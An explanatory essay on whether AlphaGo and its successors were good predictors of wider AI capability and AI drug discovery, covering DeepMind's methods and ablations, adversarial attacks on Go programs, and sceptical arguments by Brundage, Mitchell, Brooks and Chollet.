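# Narrow AI milestones as predictors of wider capability: from AlphaGo to drug discovery

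## The 2016 Go match and what people inferred from it

A narrow AI milestone is a publicly recognisable result that an AI system reaches for the first time in a single field, such as beating a champion at a board game or solving a named scientific problem. People often read such results as forecasts: if a program can do this, other programs will soon discover medicines, or match people at most intellectual work. The best-known case began in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind turned to science straight afterwards, and in 2020 its AlphaFold 2 system predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. Medicine has moved more slowly. By early December 2026 no regulator had approved a drug that the field widely accepts as AI-discovered, meaning one whose target or molecule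 researchers found mainly with AI. (The label has no agreed threshold.)

Judging whether the match was a good guide to any of this requires some definitions. A narrow system is an AI system built and trained for one task or one family of tasks, as DeepMind's AlphaGo was for Go. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a single trained model that handles many unrelated tasks. General capability is the ability of one system to do well across most kinds of intellectual work, and a system that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

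A leading indicator is an observation that tends to come before another event and changes the probability that it will follow. When a town issues more building permits, for example, more new houses usually appear a year or so later, though some permits lapse and permits for garages are poor evidence about houses. The lag is the time between a demonstration and a stated later event, such as a research result, a first use or a regulator's approval. The base rate is how often an outcome has followed in similar past cases, and much of the argument is about which cases are similar. If five of twenty similar demonstrations had led to a product within ten years, the base rate would be 25%.

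### The game and the match

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to capture each other's stones and surround territory. The rules take minutes to learn, but the board allows about 10^170 positions, more than the number of atoms in the known universe, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* project page.

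That number was one reason computers struggled. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. A comparable brute-force search was not feasible on the larger Go board. Go positions are also hard to judge. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by adding up the value of the pieces, but Go stones are all worth the same, and their pattern is what matters. Even a top-ranked professional commentating on the first game in Seoul had trouble telling who was ahead. After decades of work, the best programs before AlphaGo still played at the level of good amateurs.

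AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks. The search looked ahead through possible sequences of moves, giving more effort to the promising ones. The networks learned first from human games and then from self-play, in which the program played against copies of itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, announced the result in January 2016 in *AlphaGo* (Hassabis 2016).

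Lee Sedol, with 18 world titles, was a much harder opponent. He and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, for a prize of $1 million. AlphaGo won the first three, which decided the match. Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves, for a final score of 4–1. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that the result came a decade earlier than many had predicted.

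The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. It looked so odd that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. DeepMind estimated from its own data that a human player would have chosen it one time in 10,000. People have cited move 37 ever since as evidence that a machine can find something new. They less often cite Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which DeepMind gave the same odds. AlphaGo responded to it with an error and lost. The one-in-10,000 estimate measures how unusual a move is, not how good it is.

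### What DeepMind concluded

DeepMind drew its main conclusion before the match, when Hassabis wrote in the January announcement that AlphaGo's methods were general-purpose. He hoped that people could one day extend them to problems from climate modelling to the analysis of complex diseases. On the night of 13 March, a documentary crew filmed Hassabis walking through Seoul with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020) quotes Hassabis telling Silver, about predicting protein shapes, "I am sure we can do that now."

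This is better evidence than most stories about founders' foresight, because the prediction was filmed four years before the result. But Hassabis immediately added that he had thought it possible before the match. He told an interviewer for Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that protein folding had been on his list of suitable problems since the 1990s. The win seems to have made him more confident and to have determined when the project started, which he dated in that interview to roughly the day after the team came home.

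The company was more guarded in public that month. In a post on Google's blog after the final game, it wrote that the result "bodes well" for AI's potential on other problems, but it called the match one small step and said DeepMind was a long way from a machine that could flexibly perform the full range of human intellectual tasks.

Ten years later, the claims were less cautious. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the anniversary, Hassabis (2026) recalls knowing at the moment of victory that "the technology was ready to be applied to our real goal" of speeding up scientific discovery. The essay traces progress from AlphaGo through AlphaFold 2 to systems for mathematics and computer code, and places AGI "on the horizon". But Hassabis also acknowledges that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized", and that fundamental breakthroughs such as limitless clean energy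 will need general systems that can connect different subjects.

By its maker's own account, the scientific successes in the decade after AlphaGo came largely from other narrow systems. Hassabis does say that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use some techniques from AlphaGo and its successors. AlphaGo therefore contributed to today's general models, but it need not have been a good predictor of them. A milestone can bring techniques, money and recruits to later work even if nobody at the time could have predicted the results from it. Hassabis also runs the companies whose prospects he is describing, which is a reason to give more weight to his dated predictions than to his recollections.

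### Four claims in one

Someone who treats the Seoul match as a forecast may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

In 2016, the researchers hoped that AlphaGo's methods would work elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* reported their reasoning that DeepMind's networks had already mastered many video games, so they might also master practical tasks. That claim is hard to test when stated so loosely, but Hassabis has since made it more precise. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of possible combinations, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses the same conditions. The claim gains support when AlphaGo's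 methods solve problems that meet these conditions and that someone named in advance. It loses support when those methods fail on such problems or when different methods solve them.

Kahn reports that the AlphaFold team's first instinct was to treat proteins exactly like Go, but that it soon made better progress by training networks on known protein structures, of which public databases held about 170,000 by 2020. Whether this counts as the same method depends on how broadly "the methods" is defined. Almost every AI success since 2016 confirms the claim if the phrase means deep neural networks, but far fewer do if it means self-play with tree search. The best example of the narrower kind is probably AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements and which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

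**The same organisation will succeed elsewhere.** This inference could hold even if nobody reused any of AlphaGo's code. DeepMind had a strong team, Google's computers, and a parent company willing to absorb a loss of £470 million in 2018 alone. AlphaFold supports this claim more directly than it supports the one about methods. But citing AlphaFold alone means choosing a success in hindsight, so a fair test would cover all of DeepMind's serious attempts, including those that achieved little. Byford's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* reports that in the week of the match Hassabis's main examples of future uses were healthcare, smartphone assistants and robotics, although he said science excited him most. DeepMind's health division became involved in a controversy over patient records, and Google moved it into a new unit in 2019. A poor record across all the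 attempts would count against the claim, and so would rivals doing equally well with the same published methods.

**Practical uses will follow after a predictable time.** Hassabis offered Byford a timetable for phones, with subtle improvements within two to three years and a big step change in "four to five, five-plus years". Because that range has no upper limit, no date could prove it wrong. Evidence for a timetable would have to include many past demonstrations that led to the same kind of use after similar lags. Widely varying lags would count against it, as would a large share of cases in which the use never arrived. The path from Go to medicine is only one case, and it is hard to learn from because it has two steps. The first went from a game to protein structures, and the second goes from protein structures to drugs. There is no reason to expect the two steps to take similar times.

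The match is weakest as evidence that general capability is near. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the Deccan Herald, pointed out that AlphaGo recognised only patterns on Go boards and could not cope even with a similar game under different rules. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* argues that the more streamlined of two otherwise equal devices wins at a well-defined task because it carries no irrelevant abilities. If that is right, AlphaGo won partly because it was narrow, and its victory is a poor sign of wider capability.

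DeepMind partly answered these objections with AlphaZero, a successor that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. This showed that the method worked beyond Go, but each trained system was still narrow, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. A single system that learned unrelated skills without separate training for each would support the claim that the Go result predicted wider capability, as would a finding that AI systems good at one kind of task are reliably good at others. Repeated superhuman results from systems that can do nothing else would be evidence against it.

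In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said AGI was only a few years away, now basing his case on that year's progress in AI agents and their use of tools rather than on the Go match. Even move 37 falls short of his standard for general intelligence. He told Fast Company Middle East, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*, that a truly creative system would have to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go.

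### Five years or more than ten

The dates look simple enough in a list.

| Date | Event | Time since the match |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | – |
| 2018 | The first AlphaFold leads the field at CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures | Over 2 years |
| November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 reaches laboratory-level accuracy at CASP | 4 years 8 months |
| 2021 | Hassabis founds Isomorphic Labs to design drugs with AI | About 5 years |
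| 2024 | Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind share in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Over 8 years |
| November 2026 | Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion; its clinical trials are still ahead | 10 years 8 months |

Someone arguing that a narrow success spreads quickly could measure from the 2016 Go match to November 2020, a lag of a little under five years. AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92 out of 100 in that year's protein structure prediction contest. The organisers treat 90 or more as equivalent to an experimental measurement, and they declared the fifty-year-old problem solved. The earlier AlphaFold system took first place in 2018, but it matched experimental quality on only about three of 104 proteins, so that result would be a poor endpoint.

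Researchers began using AlphaFold 2 at almost the same time as it achieved its result. During the 2020 contest, the biologist Andrei Lupas used one of its predictions to work out, within half an hour, a structure he had been unable to solve for almost a decade. According to Hassabis, more than three million researchers were using the AlphaFold database by March 2026.

The lag between the 2016 match and an approved medicine is more than ten years and still growing, so only a minimum is known. Isomorphic Labs, the company best placed to claim descent from AlphaGo, had not yet started trials on 17 November, when it described its preclinical results as "setting the stage for clinical entry" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company evidently did not lack money. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) put the total from its three announced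 funding rounds at $7.7 billion.

The starting point also matters. AlphaFold 2 is far more closely connected to drug design than a Go program is, and only six years had passed between its result in November 2020 and the end of November 2026.

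## What experiments on Go programs measured

Whether AlphaGo's methods would work elsewhere depends partly on what those methods were and how much each contributed. DeepMind published the design in January 2016, when it announced the win over Fan Hui. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the design and reports tests of versions of the program with parts removed.

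With about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game, Go has roughly 250^150 possible sequences of moves. A program can search fewer of them by considering only plausible moves and by stopping after a few moves to estimate who is ahead. AlphaGo used neural networks both to pick the plausible moves and to make the estimate.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server, to give high probability to the moves those players made. On positions held back from training, its top choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. The team also trained a much cruder move predictor, which matched the human move only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds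 per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

The policy network had been trained to predict human moves, so the team next trained a copy of it to win. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This took a day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips well suited to running neural networks. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

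The value network estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same final result. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The whole KGS collection held only 160,000 games, so this fix depended on a computer's ability to play as many games of Go as needed.

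Tree search combines these parts. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is a possible move. Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried that move, P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum under the square root adds up N(s,b) for every legal move b, which gives the total number of simulations that have passed through the position. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5 for the Fan Hui match, controls how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have worked well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability from the policy network and few simulations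 so far.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v. In a rollout, the crude move predictor quickly plays the game to the end, giving a result, z, of +1 or −1. AlphaGo weights v and z equally, which worked better than other weightings, and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move that the most simulations have tried.

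Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position with two candidate moves. Move A has a probability of 0.7, 76 simulations and an average result of 0.20. Its bonus is 5 × 0.7 × 10 / 77, or 0.45, so it scores 0.65. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 24 simulations and an average result of 0.10. Its bonus is 5 × 0.3 × 10 / 25, or 0.60, so it scores 0.70. The next simulation tries B, even though A has the higher average. If the value network then gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a win, the combined result is 0.7, and B's average rises from 0.10 to 0.124. If time ran out then, AlphaGo would still play A, because A has 76 simulations to B's 25.

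AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, trained on human games, than with the stronger copy improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play favors the single best one. So the 2016 program still depended on human games during play as well as training.

### What each part and each processor added

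To measure the parts of AlphaGo, the team ran tournaments between versions of it and other programs, and reported the results as Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games. All the AlphaGo versions below had 5 seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
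| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| With a simpler move predictor instead of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the tournament | 1,929 |

AlphaGo still outranked Crazy Stone with any one of its three sources of judgement removed, but not with its search removed. The policy network alone rated about 400 points below Crazy Stone, which relied on tree search, a method Go programmers had used for years. AlphaGo's strength came from adding good networks to this method, and neither would have been enough alone.

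More hardware also raised AlphaGo's rating, though by uneven amounts. With 2 seconds per move and a single GPU, AlphaGo was rated 2,181. A second GPU raised that to 2,738, and eight GPUs raised it to 2,890. The version DeepMind used against Fan Hui ran across 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs and was rated 3,140. The largest version tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and was rated 3,168, only 28 points higher.

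The day before the Seoul match, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage used these figures in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) to argue that people were reading too much into AlphaGo. He wrote that nobody should infer progress in methods from a milestone before adjusting for hardware, data and effort. He could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The KGS games were a large dataset that might explain part of the result. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, some of them experts in computer Go, while one or two people at Facebook had built a competing program that was improving quickly.

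The paper's ratings allow a rough adjustment for hardware. AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone with eight GPUs and 252 points ahead with one, so about three quarters of the lead disappears. The remaining lead still means winning about four games in five, though Brundage called it slight. The ratings also contradict his claim that AlphaGo without search outperformed every existing program. The hardware comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGo, because its networks were designed for GPUs and Crazy Stone used none. Even so, Brundage was right that "the state of the art" is at least two things: what a small team can do with a modest computer, and what a large team can do with a huge one. A company can reach a milestone early by spending more, even if the methods are improving no faster than before.

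This adjustment also makes the milestone a weaker predictor for other fields. If a result needed unusual resources, similar methods may not produce similar results where nobody spends as much. Brundage still took the milestone as evidence that deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from the outcomes of their own actions, keeps improving with more hardware and data. He also said he would consider the methods more general if they reached comparable strength through self-play alone or achieved superhuman play in other games. DeepMind had done both by the end of 2017.

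### What DeepMind removed next

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play, dropped the rollouts, and gave it one network that produced both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. Tree search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself, so the program chooses its moves by search when it plays against itself. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won, and the improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

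After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the Lee version used 48. The improvement therefore did not come from more hardware during play, which answers part of Brundage's objection.

Some of AlphaGo Zero's improvement came from its network design rather than from dropping human games. When the team trained different designs on the same data, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. To isolate the effect of human data, the team trained an identical network on the KGS games. It was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached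 a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, with no search, rated 3,055, so search added more than 2,000 points.

The paper lists the knowledge of Go that was still built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had the exact rules, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. Its inputs matched the 19 by 19 grid, and it used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important. Anyone adapting the program to another game would have to replace this knowledge.

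With AlphaZero, DeepMind tried to extend the method beyond Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, stopped using rotated and reflected board positions and applied nearly identical settings to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. This was a fair test because the researchers had reasons to expect the method to work less well outside Go. The type of network they used suits Go, whose rules are the same everywhere on the board and concern neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its rank, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

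AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches, it won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games, so even these short training times involved a great deal of computing. More hardware during play also helped programs of this kind. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which described an open reconstruction of AlphaZero, found that doubling the amount of search added about 200 Elo points even to the finished program.

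The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) summarizes AlphaZero's result in a table as "generalize three games". The phrase describes the learning method, which was used to train a separate system for each game. The system that mastered chess could not play Go because its inputs and outputs were designed for a chessboard. No one tested whether learning chess first would make Go quicker to learn.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches ahead using a model it has learned of each game, whereas AlphaZero's search used the game's rules. The model turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, without reproducing the board or screen. For each imagined action, it predicts the next list, the immediate reward, the likely winner or score, and a good next move. MuZero slightly exceeded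 AlphaZero's strength in Go and matched its superhuman play in chess and shogi. It also beat the best previous program in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

Of the three results, this is the strongest evidence that methods from games could carry over to practical problems, because people rarely know the exact rules of those problems. But MuZero still had to play the real game to learn about it. In its main Atari experiment it used 20 billion frames of play per game, which would take a person more than ten years of nonstop play. Search also helped less in Atari than in Go and stopped adding much after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. The method did not directly apply to games with hidden cards, such as poker. DeepMind again trained a new system for every game.

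Over these three steps, one method came to cover many more games while needing less human knowledge for each. That supports the claim that AlphaGo's methods would spread, at least to other tasks that a computer can repeat millions of times. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about general capability, since, as Brundage had noted in 2016, researchers were still using general approaches to build narrow systems.

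### Opponents trained to beat superhuman programs

The tests described so far measured how well Go programs do against opponents who are also trying to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo against an opponent trained only to exploit it. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did.

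The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position and to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training began against weak early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules KataGo was using. After the researchers blocked early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games.

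The researchers trained a second attacker against the corrected program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often this estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than any human player. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

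Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals. A single rating cannot describe these circular results, yet people rely on one when they call a program superhuman.

Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People could use the attacker's method more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

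KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version running only 32 simulations per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version running 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own approach, by then with much more practice. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The change of network tested a suggestion that KataGo had learned a local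 rule for judging whether stones are safe and that the rule failed on large groups.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with extra practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with extra practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
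| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attackers used some variation on the ring. The variations look alike to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against another. Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against its own style of play may never explore these positions.

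The defences were partly effective. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, and protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little compute. Training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining vulnerability.

Human champions are unlikely to share this weakness, because people easily learn to defend against the ring and these programs did not, even after extensive practice. But champions may have similar weaknesses that no one has been able to search for, since nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a person. That is a reasonable objection to drawing broad lessons from this. KataGo had also been in public use since 2019 without anyone being known to have exploited the ring, which suggests that its rating was a good guide to its results in normal play.

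DeepMind never released AlphaGo, and Wang and colleagues did not attack it. The nearest evidence they describe comes from Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker won 65% of games against a private replica of AlphaZero using 800 simulations per move. DeepMind's programs therefore probably had weaknesses of the same general kind.

It is safe to assume that a person who beats Lee Sedol can also tell when a group of stones is about to die, but a program that beats him has to be tested for that skill separately. Forecasters therefore need further evidence before they infer from a program's win over a champion that it will be reliable in unfamiliar cases. When researchers looked for such evidence in Go, they found evidence of unreliability instead.

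### What made Go suitable

Four properties of Go made all these experiments possible. The rules specify exactly which moves are legal and what they do. Both players have full information because everything relevant is on the board. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, playing out any sequence of moves to the exact position that would occur in a real game. It can also score the game automatically, which lets it determine quickly, reliably and with little computation whether an attempt succeeded. Other problems share these properties to very different degrees.

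| Property | Protein structure | Mathematics in a formal language | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | In principle, but too costly to calculate exactly | Yes | No |
| Full information | Mostly: the sequence is known, but surroundings can matter | Yes | No |
| Perfect simulator | No | Yes | No |
| Automatic scoring | Only where a laboratory has already measured the answer | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem | No |

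Mathematics comes closest to Go, if people write it in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Each step in a proof is then like a legal move, and the checker detects when the proof is complete. It cannot test whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Ordinary written mathematics has no such checker, so someone must translate a problem into a formal language before a method like AlphaGo's can work on it.

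Protein structure looks much less like Go. The physics that folds a protein is well understood, but a computer cannot follow every atom accurately for long enough to serve as a perfect simulator. The field instead had data from structures that laboratories had already measured. Programs could learn from these known answers, and the organisers of the prediction contest could use them to score the programs' attempts. The problem met Hassabis's conditions through data and lacked the simulator that self-play and search depended on in Go, so AlphaFold 2's success is weak evidence for those two methods.

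Drug trials have none of the four properties. Researchers do not know all the rules by which a human body responds to a new molecule, and they cannot observe everything relevant about a patient. No simulator can replace the trial. Results take months or years, and they are statistical comparisons between groups of people, so chance can make a useless drug look helpful or hide the benefit of a good one. MuZero's ability to learn unknown rules would not solve this, because it learned them by playing each game an enormous number of times. AlphaGo Zero finished 4.9 million games in three days, while a company may run only a handful of trials on a drug before applying for approval.

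## Arguments about moving from one skill to general ability

Decades before AlphaGo, philosophers and computer scientists were already arguing about whether mastering a game is a step towards general capability. Experiments on Go programs cannot settle that question, though they can measure how well a method carries over from one game to the next. Sceptics mostly argue that a particular success is poor evidence of wider ability. Several have also predicted what machines would still be unable to do, and those predictions can easily be wrong even if the argument about evidence is right.

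### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were wrong to believe that every improvement in their programs, however trivial, was a step along a continuum towards true intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes both brothers and finds the same belief in how people described Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

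The argument has two premises. The first is that success at a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence only if more work of the same kind would eventually lead there. The second is that we cannot tell from the success whether it would, because further work may run into an obstacle that has not yet come up. The conclusion is that a narrow success alone does not justify concluding that general intelligence is getting closer.

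This shows that a first step does not prove wider ability will follow, but it can still be evidence. If neural networks had failed at Go, people would reasonably have expected less of them elsewhere, so their success must be some evidence of wider ability, even if it is weak.

Following Dreyfus, Mitchell says the usual obstacle is common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of objects, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations. Mitchell's examples of technologies that had proved harder than expected were self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. Five years later, conversational companions have arrived as chatbots, and driverless taxis have arrived in part. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reports that Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, with remote staff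 who can instruct a car when its software cannot handle a situation. By mid-2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home. Mitchell also expected AI's cycle of booms and funding collapses to continue but set no date for the next collapse, and none had come by December 2026.

GPT-3 fits Mitchell's argument less well than the other systems on her list. Someone had called it a "step toward general intelligence", and that description has held up much better than similar ones of Deep Blue and Watson. Larger networks trained on more text did lead to models that handle a far wider range of tasks, though whether this approach will lead to AGI is still open. The first-step fallacy is a sound warning, but nobody in 2021 could have used it to distinguish GPT-3 from Deep Blue.

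### Performance and competence

Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) that people read too much into AI results because they infer a machine's general ability from one skill, as they would a person's. If a stranger gives us clear directions, we assume that she can also tell us how to pay on the bus. Anyone who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could play. Brooks wrote that the image-labelling programs of the time had "no chance" of answering such questions.

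The argument is that people's skills come in bundles, so seeing one is good evidence of the others, whereas engineers can build a machine that has one skill without the rest. A machine's performance at a task therefore does not justify the estimate of competence that we would make for a person who performed equally well.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to chess. Chess programs outplay every human, but the brute-force ones he described could not explain to a learner why one type of move is better than another. The ring attack on KataGo, a Go program, also supports his argument.

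Brooks was right about the programs he was describing, but a general-purpose model can now both label the Frisbee photograph and answer the questions about it. His premise about machines therefore no longer holds as a general rule. When developers train one model on text about almost everything, it gains many skills together, though not necessarily the same combination a person would have.

Unlike most sceptics, Brooks publishes dated predictions and marks them every year. In January 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts large language models as a success for this prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the new thing would be. The mark is generous, because deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and large language models are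 trained this way. In 2017 Brooks had called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", but the same approach went on to produce large language models.

His predictions about robots have been more accurate so far. He expected no robot before 2028 that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. By mid-2026 he had seen no reliable demonstration of a robot helping with even one of these tasks.

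### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the sceptical case more precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. Chollet argues that this reasoning fails for machines because developers can instead build in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or supply enormous amounts of practice. Either can raise a program's score without improving its ability to learn anything else. A high score on a task that the developers knew about in advance therefore does not measure that ability.

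Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good response to each situation and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could in principle master any given video game, but it would be useless at anything else. Nobody could store a dense sample of Go's 10^170 positions, so AlphaGo's networks must have generalised well from positions they had seen to positions they had not, though only within Go.

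Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to go beyond them. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

His formal version separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For AlphaZero, the learner is the training procedure, and the skill program is the finished network for one game. A match against a champion tests only the finished program. The learner looks much less impressive when judged only by how much practice it needed. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million.

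Chollet's best example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

He also wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. That was soon out of date, because MuZero extended the approach to Atari games and AlphaProof later extended it to mathematics.

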